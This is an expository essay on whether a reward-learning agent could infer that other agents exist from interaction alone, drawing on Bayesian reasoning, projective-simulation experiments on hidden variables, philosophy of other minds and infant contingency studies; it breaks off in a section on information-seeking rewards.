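# Whether a learning agent can infer that other agents exist from rewarded interaction alone

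## The learner, the question and what would count as an answer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to collect reward by trial and error. The agent acts, perceives something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next. Nobody tells it what its world contains. Suppose part of what it perceives comes from another agent, such as an unseen teacher trying to help it, and nothing labels that part as the teacher's. Could the learner infer from the interaction alone that another agent exists?

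Whether a learner can infer that other agents exist depends a good deal on what counts as inferring it, and on how much the designer built into the learner.

### The interaction loop

Time runs in rounds. In round $t$ the learner receives an observation $o_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. When it chooses, all it has to go on is its history,

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

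and its policy is the rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ that gives the probability of each action after each history. Everything that is not the learner goes into a single box, the environment, which is also just a rule: it gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given all that came before. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, takes this loop from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter puts the action first and the observation and reward after it, which only changes the bookkeeping.

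The loop consists of the learner and its environment. If there is a teacher, it is part of the environment, just as inanimate objects are, and the learner can encounter it only as a pattern in the observations and rewards.

A small example makes this concrete, and it will come back often. Each round there are two doors. One pays 1 and the other pays 0, and each door is equally likely to be the paying one. Before the learner chooses, a light may appear over one of the doors. Three different worlds could lie behind the light:

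| World | When the light appears | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| NOISE | in half the rounds | over a random door |
| FIXED MECHANISM | in half the rounds | over the paying door 80% of the time |
| RESPONSIVE SOURCE | in 90% of rounds after an error, 10% after a success | over the paying door 80% of the time |

An error is a choice of the door that pays 0. The first round follows neither an error nor a success, so the light appears in that round with probability one half in all three worlds. The learner has two possible actions, two possible rewards and three possible observations (no light, left light, right light). It receives the observations as three distinct symbols and does not know that they are lights.

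The rules don't specify what the RESPONSIVE SOURCE is. A teacher who steps in after mistakes could behave this way, and so could a relay controlled by the previous payoff.

### What "from interaction alone" excludes

Learning from "rewarded interaction alone" means that no input is labelled with what it is about or who produced it. The learner also has no separate channel for input from a teacher. Many systems that learn from people have such a channel, but a learner that has one already knows which of its inputs come from somebody, which answers part of the question in advance. A built-in detector for faces or voices would cause the same problem.

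The learner also cannot be trained on human text, because the people who wrote it already had the concept of other agents. If a language model outputs that it is talking to a teacher, the idea of a teacher came from those writers. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) go further and deny that language models represent anything, arguing that the models do not treat text as utterances with a communicative intent behind them. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees, since the text does come from people. The reason for excluding human text here holds whichever view is right.

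To learn anything, the learner must still start with a memory, a learning algorithm and a built-in leaning towards certain regularities over others. Oved and colleagues argue for running philosophical thought experiments as simulations, because the designer of a simulation has to spell out details that an armchair story leaves vague. They list several settings a designer can vary, including an agent's senses, its memory capacity, and its innate theories of physics, biology, language and other minds. The learner in this question has no innate theory of other minds.

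*Representing Knowledge as Predictions* (Ring, 2021) works through a thought experiment in which an artificial agent builds abstract knowledge in layers, starting with only its raw senses and actions. The agent learns "forecasts", which are predictions about features it already has, and each forecast can then serve as a feature for further forecasts to predict. The thought experiment illustrates how knowledge for a learner without labels could consist of expectations about what its own senses will register if it acts in a certain way. Any concept this learner formed of another agent would have to be built from such expectations.

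### Three things "infers that another agent exists" could mean

The weakest reading requires only sensitivity, meaning that the learner's behavior changes with the other agent's. A learner that always picks the lit door passes this test whenever a teacher controls the light. Sensitivity is not enough to show inference, because a tomato plant is also sensitive to whoever waters it, and we don't think the plant infers anything.

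On a stronger reading, the learner must track the other agent. This means that a memory cell or pattern of activation inside the learner varies with a hidden fact about the other agent, such as whether it is present, what its goal is or what it will do next. An observer who could read that internal state would learn something about the other agent.

The strongest reading is attribution, in which the learner gives high probability to a hypothesis that describes the source as an agent. An agent here means something that selects its outputs based on a goal and what it has perceived.

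In practice, a learner can show some of the three without the others. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes a game in which two artificial agents, a principal and an assistant, collect fruit. The principal is told whether lemons or plums are wanted, and the assistant has to find out by watching the principal. After 40,000 training steps the assistant goes for the correct fruit, even when a human plays the principal. This behaviour certainly shows sensitivity. It probably shows tracking too, since something in the assistant has to carry "lemons" or "plums" from the watching to the collecting, unless the assistant simply copies the principal's latest move. There is little reason to speak of attribution, because an assistant with the rule "collect whatever that moving shape collects" would do as well as one that took the shape to want lemons.

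*Chimpanzee minds* makes the same distinction for animals. According to its behavioural abstraction hypothesis, a chimpanzee can group pursed lips and bristling hair as a threat display, predict that a charge will follow, and get out of the way. This leaves open whether it also thinks the other animal is angry. A learner could track behaviour very well without attributing mental states to anything.

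The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* is at the other end. It predicts what an agent will do after observing that agent a few times, and it passes a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which the right answer depends on recognising that somebody has a false belief. This looks much more like attribution, but the network's designers built it to model agents, so it never had to discover that agents exist.

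### Weighing hypotheses

Attribution needs a way for evidence to raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. The standard one is Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a history $h$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid h)}{P(H_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(h \mid H_1)}{P(h \mid H_2)}.$$

The left side is the odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ after seeing the data, and the first factor on the right is the odds before. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the data are under $H_1$ than under $H_2$. If a learner starts out thinking $H_1$ a thousand times less likely than $H_2$, then sees data 50,000 times more probable under $H_1$, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of $H_1$, a probability of about 98%.

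The learner's own choices are part of the history, and one might worry that they count as evidence too. They do not. The probability of $n$ full rounds under a hypothesis $H$ is a product,

$$P(h \mid H) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(o_t \mid \text{past}, H)\; \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(r_t \mid h_t, a_t, H),$$

and the middle term, the policy, is the same whichever hypothesis is true, so it cancels in the ratio. Only what comes back from the environment counts. The choices still matter in another way, because they settle which situations the learner gets to see.

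*Blueprints of the Mind*, from the University of Basel, uses this scheme to describe human cognition. In its account, the mind keeps a space of hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each, and uses them to make inferences about events, other agents and itself. Two features of the scheme make it awkward to apply to this learner.

The ratio compares only the hypotheses on a list that somebody has to supply. If the list explicitly includes "there is a teacher", the designer has already supplied much of what the learner was meant to infer. AIXI's list includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. Some of those environments contain agents, but none is labelled that way, so deciding which ones do requires a further criterion.

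Some hypotheses predict exactly the same things. For example, suppose a teacher and a relay would both follow the RESPONSIVE SOURCE rule exactly. Every history then has the same probability under both hypotheses, whatever the learner does, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Any preference between them has to come from the prior odds or from a source that does more than follow this rule.

### Theory of mind

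The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

The test subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor trying to get at bananas that were out of reach. The bananas were hanging from the ceiling, lying outside the cage, or behind a box, which in the last tape was full of cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape in its final seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks.

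Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was simply matching objects, because every object appeared in every scene. They could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of events by association, or that she was using empathy, choosing what she herself would do in the actor's place. Empathy in this sense attributes a purpose to the actor, but no knowledge. To distinguish it from a fuller theory of mind, they proposed changing the actor. If Sarah's choices depend on who is in the cage, she is not just consulting her own preferences. They conceded that the first experiment could not decide among these accounts. The same will be true of most things a learner does at the two doors, because a correct choice is consistent with several explanations.

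There are also positions between tracking behaviour and fully attributing minds. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes one of them, a "minimal theory of mind" in which an individual tracks others' beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs.

### The problem of other minds

Philosophers have long asked how anybody can know that other people have minds, given that each person has direct access only to their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces the traditional answer to John Stuart Mill, who argued from analogy. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know from my own case that feeling requires such a body. They also show outward signs that I know feelings cause in me. So they probably have feelings too.

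Critics found this argument weak because nobody can check its conclusion, even in principle, and because it generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one of two hundred similar cars on a freeway and concluding that the others have one too. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, rejected the argument's starting point, denying that anyone learns what thoughts and feelings are from their own case. Alec Hyslop tried to repair the argument with the principle that like causes have like effects: if states of my body cause my mental states, then similar bodily states in others should cause similar mental states in them.

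The main alternative is inference to the best explanation. We believe in other minds for the same reason we believe in electrons, because nothing else explains what we observe nearly as well. Robert Pargetter compared this explanation with rivals, such as God working other people like puppets, and found them implausible. The approach has the advantage of applying even to creatures that look and act nothing like us. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone cannot justify the inference, and that we still have to draw on what we know from our own case.

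The learner at the doors has an easier problem than Mill's in one respect, because it only has to show that the source pursues a goal, not that it feels anything. In most other respects its problem is harder. Mill could see the people he wondered about, but the learner sees no body and no behaviour that it knows to be like its own. It picks doors, and the other agent, if there is one, switches a light. Both of Mill's premises therefore fail, and so does Hyslop's repair, which requires the learner and the other agent to have similar physical states. That leaves inference to the best explanation, which for this learner means combining prior odds with likelihood ratios. Melnyk's objection applies to this approach with some force, because the only agent the learner could use as a model is itself, and it may have no representation of itself.

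The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes all this from the conceptual problem of why one even thinks that there are other minds. Human beings already have that thought and can leave the problem to philosophers, but this learner faces it in practice because it cannot assign a probability to a hypothesis it cannot form.

### A thought experiment that comes close

The short story *Feature Selection* may be the closest thing in print to this question. Its narrator wakes with no memory and receives two streams of numbers, one in sequences of 671,187 integers and the other in sequences of ten to fifteen. Then the short sequences stop, and the narrator feels an urge to output something. It writes zeros, and at the same moment feels a sharp pain and receives another short sequence. It concludes that the pain is a punishment and that the short sequence is the answer it should have given.

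A blind guess would have about a 1 in 2^88 chance of being right. The narrator narrows the search by assuming that a punishment exists to control behaviour. If so, there must be some way to get the answer right, and the only place left to look is the long sequence. The narrator tabulates features of the long sequences against their labels and gets 40% of the available reward, then 60%, then all of it.

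The narrator wonders who wrote the labels only after the reward has lost its appeal. Three of the labels depend on where a pattern starts, modulo 3, a distinction the narrator would never have drawn by itself. It concludes that whoever wrote them must have divided the sequences into threes. Each group of three turns out to be the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and the labels describe colours and shapes. The narrator realises with dismay that it is an image classifier in training.

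The story's narrator already had full reward before it thought about the author, so it did so out of idle curiosity, not because reward required it. The narrator also breaks most of the restrictions above. It can write Python, recognises the standard code for letters, has the concepts of punishment and correction, and assumes from the opening lines that "someone" is sending the data. The characters in *That Alien Message*, another story, are more cautious. When they see a pattern in the changing brightness of the stars, one of them points out that they do not know that it is a message or that humanlike motives lie behind it. But they already know what a message is, whereas a learner under the restrictions must first work out whether anything unobserved lies behind its inputs at all.

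## Inferring an unobserved cause

One of the two doors is set to give a reward before the learner chooses, and the learner cannot see which one. The identity of the rewarded door affects the light in the FIXED MECHANISM world but not in the NOISE world. Telling these worlds apart is about the smallest discovery a learner could make about something it does not observe.

Suppose it has seen 20 lights, 16 of them over the door that turned out to pay. (It always finds out afterwards, because a payoff of 0 means that the other door was the right one.) Under NOISE, a light has a probability of 0.5 of appearing over the paying door. Under FIXED MECHANISM the probability is 0.8. Each light over the paying door therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each light over the wrong door multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Rounds without a light leave the ratio unchanged, because the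 light appears in half the rounds in both worlds. Altogether,

$$1.6^{16} \times 0.4^{4} \approx 1845 \times 0.0256 \approx 47,$$

so the data are about 47 times more probable under FIXED MECHANISM.

A learner that started with even odds should now be about 98% confident that the light is related to the paying door. A learner that initially thought the mechanism a thousand times less likely than noise should still give it a probability below 5%, and would need about 36 lights at the same hit rate to reach even odds. The ratio is sensitive to the count. With 14 of the 20 lights over the paying door, it drops to about 3, and with 13 it slightly favours noise.

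### Memorising or positing

All of this assumes that somebody has already given the learner both hypotheses. But the learner can use the light to win more often without any hypothesis about it. It could keep a table with one row for each of its three observations and record which door has been rewarded more often after each. It would soon pick the lit door whenever there was a light, winning 80% of those rounds and half of the others, or 65% overall. No learner can do better in FIXED MECHANISM, however much it understands.

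Positing a hidden variable becomes useful when the same hidden fact affects several observations. Suppose a learner finds that an object pushes a scale down a long way and hardly moves when hit. It can memorise these as two separate facts, or it can suppose that the object has a property, heaviness, that explains both. If it supposes the property and then meets another object that hardly moves when hit, it can predict the scale reading without weighing the object, whereas a learner that only memorised the two facts would have to guess.

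### Projective simulation

Projective simulation is a simple design for learning agents that makes this difference easy to see. Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, proposed it as a model in which memory is a network of "clips", small pieces of remembered experience. In the most basic version, one layer of clips stands for the agent's possible percepts and a second layer for its possible actions, with a weighted connection from every percept to every action. A percept activates its clip, the activation hops at random along the connections, and when it reaches an action clip the agent performs that action. If $h_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from clip $i$ to clip $j$, the probability of hopping from $i$ to $j$ is

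$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_k h_{ik}}.$$

All weights start at 1. After each round they change according to

$$h_{ij}^{(t+1)} = h_{ij}^{(t)} - \gamma\,\bigl(h_{ij}^{(t)} - 1\bigr) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the walk used the connection,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a forgetting rate that pulls every weight back towards 1. With two actions and no forgetting, a single reward of 1 raises the probability of the rewarded action from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine such rewards raise it to 10/11.

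Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrated the design with an "invasion game" that resembles the two doors. A defender has to block the door where an attacker will appear next. Before moving, the attacker shows a symbol, such as an arrow, but the defender does not know what the symbols mean. If the defender never forgets, its success rate approaches 100%. Another agent's intention lies behind every symbol, but the defender learns only a strong connection from each symbol to a move. These connections form the same kind of table as in the previous section, with weights in place of counts.

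### Twenty-seven objects

In *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022) asked what such an agent would need to go further. Their agent encounters 27 objects but perceives each one only as a number from 1 to 27. Each object has a mass, a size and an electric charge. Each of these hidden variables can take three values, and every combination occurs exactly once. The agent can't tell an object's mass, size or charge from its number alone.

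There are six experiments, two for each variable. An object's mass determines what happens on a scale and when something hits it. Its charge determines how it behaves near a test charge and how far it deflects a compass needle. Its size determines the outcomes of grasping it and submerging it in water. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, so the agent has 18 possible predictions. In each round it receives a random object and picks one prediction, which also determines the experiment. It gets a reward only if the prediction is correct. Six of the 18 predictions are correct for any object, so random guessing succeeds one time in three. Training lasted five million rounds.

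A basic agent with two layers of clips can learn this task, but it has to learn the outcome for each of the 27 × 6 = 162 pairs of object and experiment separately. Eva and colleagues added a third layer between the objects and the predictions, made up of nine clips that have no meaning at the start. Every object connects to all nine, each of the nine connects to all 18 predictions, and every walk must pass through exactly one of these nine clips. In effect, the agent labels the object and then predicts the outcome from the label alone.

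Because of this, what the agent learns about one object also affects its predictions about others. If the walk goes from object 14 through intermediate clip 3 to a correct prediction of a high scale reading, both connections become stronger. Any other object whose walk reaches clip 3 is then more likely to get the same prediction, which earns a reward only if that object is heavy too. Over many rounds, walks from heavy objects tend to pass through clip 3 and walks from the other objects through different clips.

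The agent also needed a rule that Eva and colleagues call "boredom". Without it, the agent could find one correct prediction for an object and repeat it forever for full reward, never learning how the object behaves in the other five experiments. Under the rule, once the agent strongly favours one outcome of an experiment for a given object, it rejects predictions about that experiment and starts the walk again, until it has settled all six. Reward for correct predictions alone would not have produced the variables. The earlier *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) encouraged exploration through its tasks instead. They required agents to estimate a hidden property such as mass, so experimenting was itself useful, and the agents learned to weigh the downside of more experiments against the risk of a wrong answer.

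### When a group of clips counts as a variable

Nobody can tell from clip 3 alone that it relates to mass, so Eva and colleagues needed a criterion for when clips represent a variable. They define a variable as a property for which every object has exactly one value, such as mass, where every object is either light, medium or heavy. A set of intermediate clips represents a variable if every object connects strongly to at least one clip in the set (the set is exhaustive) and to no more than one (it is exclusive).

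They measure both on the trained weights. For a set of clips $\tilde I$ taken from the full layer $I$,

$$\text{exh}(\tilde I) = \sum_s w_s \log \frac{\max_{i \in \tilde I} P(i \mid s)}{\max_{i \in I \setminus \tilde I} P(i \mid s)}, \qquad \text{excl}(\tilde I) = \sum_s w_s \log \frac{\max_{i \in \tilde I} P(i \mid s)}{\text{second-max}_{i \in \tilde I}\, P(i \mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ runs over the objects, and the weights $w_s$ give more influence to objects that might violate the condition. An ideal agent would go from each object to its mass clip, its size clip and its charge clip with probability 1/3 each. For the set of three mass clips, the best clip inside the set is then as probable as the best one outside, so the first measure is 0. A negative value means some objects have no good label in the set. In the ideal case, the second measure grows without limit as the probabilities of the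 other two mass clips approach zero. It falls towards 0 when an object has two competing labels.

A second method works backwards from the predictions. It groups experiments whose outcomes depend on the same clips and treats each group as evidence of one variable. In the agent that Eva and colleagues examined in detail, both methods identified clips 2, 6 and 7 as one variable and clips 3, 4 and 8 as another. Only the second method clearly identified the third variable, in clips 0, 1 and 5.

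If a variable affected only one experiment, a clip for its value would just copy that experiment's outcome, and there would be no reason to say that the agent had represented anything behind the outcome. Eva and colleagues accept this, which is why they gave each variable two experiments.

### How well it worked

The three-layer agents reached a success rate of at least 90%. Eva and colleagues applied the second method to 20 of them and found an average of 3.00 hidden variables per agent (standard deviation 0.32). These figures would fit eighteen agents with three variables, one with two and one with four. The average number of experiments per variable was 2.05, compared with the true number of 2.

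The agents distinguished the values less clearly. They used an average of 7.65 distinct clips instead of the ideal nine, so a typical agent lacked a clear label for one or two values.

The best evidence that the intermediate clips help the agent predict comes from a test on a new case. Eva and colleagues withheld all feedback on one pair of object and experiment, then checked the agent's predictions for it. Two-layer agents stayed at one-third accuracy because they had learned nothing about that pair. Three-layer agents averaged 69%, which is a large advantage, but the standard deviation was 25 percentage points, so some agents probably did much worse than others.

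The drawback was that the agents learned very slowly. A two-layer agent gets to around 90% within 10,000 rounds, and the three-layer agents trained for 500 times as long. Learning was even slower in larger environments. Eva and colleagues trained for half a million rounds with two hidden variables and for 100 million with five. A learner that only encounters familiar situations would do better by memorising.

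Eva and colleagues write that the agent itself can make the essential inference that a variable exists. This seems a little generous, because the researchers, not the agent, read the weights and grouped the clips. Nothing in the agent marks clips 3, 4 and 8 as three values of one variable, and it has no use for that information. The agent certainly tracks mass. It also uses this to predict an outcome for which it never received feedback, which the defender in the invasion game could not do.

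### What the designers supplied

The environment is much simpler than the one this learner faces. Outcomes are deterministic, whereas the light at the two doors is wrong one time in five. Each experiment depends on exactly one variable, and each outcome corresponds to exactly one value. All objects are equally common. The designers also set the number of intermediate clips to the number of variables times the number of values, which requires knowing the answer to the problem. This may not matter much, since in preliminary tests extra clips slowed learning only slightly, although too few seriously hindered it.

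A more basic limitation is that the object's number determines everything about it. Object 14 has the same mass every time, so the agent can store the right label for it. Storing a label would not work for a hidden teacher, because the same light could appear whether or not the teacher was there.

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, extended the design to cases of this kind. In one of their tasks, a hungry agent stands in front of a door with a lever. When a light comes on, the agent must wait one step before pressing the lever to get food. If it presses too early, it has to start again. The agent perceives the same thing before and after the wait (light on, still hungry), so no table from current percepts to actions can solve the task reliably. Pazem and colleagues gave each observation two clips, or "clones", that could develop different connections,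 and the agents rewarded themselves for correctly predicting what they would perceive next. Most agents came to use one clone for the moment when the light comes on and the other for the moment after waiting. They used only what had happened before to separate two hidden states that their senses could not distinguish. However, the designers still chose the number of clones, and some of the agents that pursued the food from the start never settled on a workable model.

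Some theories of animal learning go further and let the number of hidden causes grow. In the theory of conditioning in *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal infers a new "latent cause" when the existing ones fail to predict what it perceives. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the example of a light that used to precede a shock and no longer does. A standard reinforcement learner gradually revises its estimate of what the light predicts. A latent-cause learner may instead infer that a second cause now produces lights without shocks, and keep what it learned about the first. This would have helped the defender in the invasion game. When the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the defender had to overwrite its old connections, and it would have had to do so again if the attacker had switched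 back. A latent-cause learner could keep both sets. The designer still has to build in the tendency to infer new causes, but no longer has to specify how many there are.

### Predicting well without the cause

Recent work on planetary orbits gives some reason to doubt that a learner with enough data will find the hidden cause simply because doing so improves its predictions. This evidence bears only indirectly on an agent that learns from rewarded interaction, because the networks studied learn to predict recorded sequences and neither act nor receive rewards.

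In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. They found a similar pattern in a network trained on the board game Othello. When they trained it to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but its version allowed the same next moves as the real board. The network seems to have kept just enough of the hidden state to predict the next move.

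In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that this outcome depends on the design. They trained a transformer on continuous coordinates instead of the thousands of separate bins used by Vafa and colleagues, added noise to its inputs during training, and varied how many past positions it received. With only two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force from the transformer's internal activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The transformer given 100 positions made better predictions.

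The two groups tested different things, so this does not quite overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the network, but not whether the network would rely on it in a new task, which was Vafa and colleagues' question. Both of Liu's networks represented something that was never in their input, either the force or the dimensions of an ellipse, and which one depended on how much of the past the network was given. Eva and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that several sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations. A learner at the two doors could therefore become very good at predicting the light using hidden variables that do not correspond to a teacher at all.

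A learner could find exactly the right variables without finding another agent. Mass and charge are hidden causes, but a learner that had identified both would have no reason to think anyone else existed. The lights have the same limitation. They are equally reliable in RESPONSIVE SOURCE and FIXED MECHANISM, so 16 hits out of 20 is equally good evidence for either. *Secret Agents* reports that infants of ten and twelve months can infer a hidden agent behind a moving object, but they start with more than bare numbers. One difference between a mass and a teacher is that a teacher might react to what the learner did in the previous round, whereas an object's weight stays the same.

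## Detecting that something responds

A learner can tell RESPONSIVE SOURCE from FIXED MECHANISM only by when the light appears. In RESPONSIVE SOURCE, the light appears in 90% of rounds after an error and 10% after a success, while in FIXED MECHANISM it appears in half the rounds, whatever the learner has done. When what a learner perceives depends on what it has just done, psychologists call the relationship a contingency.

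Each round after the first either fits the responsive pattern (a light after an error, or no light after a success) or breaks it. A round that fits has a probability of 0.9 under RESPONSIVE SOURCE and 0.5 under FIXED MECHANISM, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8. A round that breaks the pattern multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If nine out of ten such rounds fit, then

$$1.8^9 \times 0.2 \approx 198 \times 0.2 \approx 40,$$

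and the data are about 40 times more probable if the source is responsive. With eight fitting rounds the ratio drops to about 4, and with seven the data favour the fixed mechanism by 2 to 1.

This evidence builds up quickly. A learner that starts out thinking a responsive source is a thousand times less likely than a fixed mechanism would reach even odds after about 19 rounds, if nine in ten rounds keep fitting the responsive source. Starting from the same odds, it took 36 lights, or about 72 rounds, to reach even odds that the light was related to the rewarded door.

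The calculation makes the strong assumption that the learner knows how often the light appears under each hypothesis. Suppose it doesn't, and it sees the light after nine of ten consecutive errors. A responsive source could produce this, but so could a lamp that is on 90% of the time regardless of what the learner does. To tell these apart, the learner also has to see how often the light appears after successes. Detecting a contingency therefore means comparing two rates, and the learner's behaviour determines how much it finds out about each.

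### Infants and responsive objects

In 1972 the psychologist John Watson published an experiment on two-month-old infants with mobiles hanging above their cribs. According to Butko and Movellan's *Detecting contingencies* (2010), some of the infants could turn the mobile by moving their heads, while for a control group it moved regardless of what they did. After four daily ten-minute sessions and about 200 responses, there was evidence that the first group had learned to control the mobile. These infants had also started to smile and coo at it. Watson proposed that infants use contingency to identify their caregivers. *Infomax Control as a Model of Real Time Behavior* (Movellan, 2005) adds that Watson thought contingency was a more important cue than the look of a human face.

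If Watson was right, the infants had reached a false conclusion, because a mobile is not a caregiver.

*The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem* (Movellan and Watson, 2002) describes a similar experiment with older infants, which Movellan and Watson ran in 1986. Twenty-eight infants, about ten months old, sat on their mothers' laps facing a robot head that did not look human. It was a box with abstract patterns on its sides, and it could flash lights, make sounds and turn. For 14 of the infants, the robot responded when they vocalised or suddenly moved an arm or leg. Movellan watched the infant and signalled these behaviours to the robot with a joystick, but the infants could not see that a person was involved.

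The other 14 infants formed the control group. Movellan and Watson paired each of them with an infant in the responsive group, and the robot repeated the lights, sounds and turns that the responsive-group infant had experienced, with the same timing. Both infants in a pair saw the same amount of robot activity, but none of it depended on what the control infant did. This control allowed Movellan and Watson to test whether infants were reacting to the robot's responsiveness or just to its activity.

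Over three and a half minutes, infants with the responsive robot vocalised or made sudden movements about 10.3 times a minute, compared with 1.8 times for the control infants, who soon looked bored. One infant "conversed" with the responsive robot so loudly that a member of staff came in to check whether something was wrong.

Movellan and Watson then tested whether the infants would follow the robot's "gaze". The robot turned to one side and stayed there for seven seconds. Infants in the responsive group looked the same way in 32% of the test trials, and control infants in 18%. This is weaker evidence than the difference in vocalising because the difference is smaller and has another possible explanation. During the interaction, the responsive robot had turned towards a box beside it when the box made sounds, so these infants could have learned to expect something worth seeing when the robot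 turned. However, when the robot turned towards a box on its other side, which had been inactive, they also looked at that box more often than the control infants did.

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, ran a larger experiment without this complication. Eighty-three twelve-month-olds each spent a minute facing either an adult stranger or a brown furry object the size of a dog. The object had a face or no face, and it either beeped and flashed in response to the infant or produced the same amount of activity on a schedule taken from another infant's session. Then it turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers subtracted the number of looks in the wrong direction from the number in the direction of the turn:

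| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

Infants followed the object's turn if it had a face or had been responsive, but not if it had neither. The learner at the two doors has no built-in face detector, so the faceless objects are the relevant comparison. Fourteen of 20 infants looked mostly in the direction of the turn when the faceless object had been responsive, and 6 of 19 did when it had not.

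The infants' own interaction with the object may not fully explain the result. Before each session, an assistant greeted the object, and only the responsive version beeped back, so some infants had already seen it take part in something like a conversation.

The two teams also interpret the results differently. Johnson and colleagues think infants probably follow the turn because they attribute intentions to the object. Movellan and Watson suggest that infants group things by how they respond, and then treat a new object as they treat the rest of its group. A group might include some people, animals and toys but exclude other people. On this view, infants track how a thing responds and need not attribute anything to it. The looking times are compatible with both views.

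### The best way to test for a response

Some infants in Movellan and Watson's study seemed to be testing the robot. They vocalised, and if the robot responded they went still and watched it for about ten seconds before vocalising again. These pauses became shorter as the session went on. Butko and Movellan wanted to know whether this was a good way to find out if something is responsive, so they worked out the best way to do it.

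Their model is a "baby robot" whose only sensor is a microphone that registers whether there is sound, and whose only actuator is a loudspeaker that is either on or off. In each 0.8-second time step, the robot either vocalises or stays silent. A hidden variable $S$ equals 1 if a responsive agent is present and 0 if not. The robot never observes $S$ and has to infer it from the history of its own vocalisations and the sounds it has registered.

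What the microphone registers depends on how long ago the robot last vocalised. There are three periods, each with its own activation rate, which is the probability that the microphone registers a sound in any one step:

| Period | When it occurs | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback | when the robot hears its own voice | $K_1$ |
| Response | about 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after a vocalisation | $K_2$ |
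| Background | after that, until the robot vocalises again | $K_3$ |

To choose realistic timings, Butko and Movellan had four people, aged 4, 6, 24 and 35, talk to a humanoid robot as if it were a baby, and recorded how soon they replied.

If no responsive agent is present, nothing special happens during the response period, so $K_2 = K_3$. If one is present, the two rates are independent. Some rooms are noisier than others and some people respond more than others, so the robot does not know any of the rates in advance and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To detect an agent, it must therefore infer whether $K_2$ and $K_3$ differ. The self-feedback rate does not help, since the robot hears itself whether or not an agent is present.

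Suppose the microphone has registered sound in $p_2$ steps of the response period and silence in $q_2$, and has done so in $p_3$ and $q_3$ steps of the background period. The likelihood ratio for a responsive agent is then

$$L = \frac{\dfrac{p_2!\,q_2!}{(p_2+q_2+1)!}\times\dfrac{p_3!\,q_3!}{(p_3+q_3+1)!}}{\dfrac{(p_2+p_3)!\,(q_2+q_3)!}{(p_2+p_3+q_2+q_3+1)!}}.$$

The numerator fits a separate rate to each period, and the denominator fits a single rate to both. Because the agent hypothesis has two rates to adjust, it spreads its probability over more possibilities, so it fares worse than the single-rate hypothesis when the two rates turn out to be similar.

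The same formula applies to the two doors, with rounds after an error replacing the response period and rounds after a success replacing the background. Suppose a learner has seen five rounds of each kind, with a light in all five after errors and in one of the five after successes. Nine of the ten rounds fit the responsive pattern, as in the earlier calculation, but the ratio is about 13 instead of 40 because the learner has to estimate the rates from the same data. If all ten rounds had followed errors, the ratio would be exactly 1, regardless of how many had a light.

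### Information as a reward

A robot that wants to settle the question therefore needs data from both periods. Butko and Movellan gave it a reason to collect them by rewarding it for reducing its own uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

$$H(S \mid h_t) = -\sum_{s=0}^{1} p(s \mid h_t)\,\log_2 p(s \mid h_t).$$

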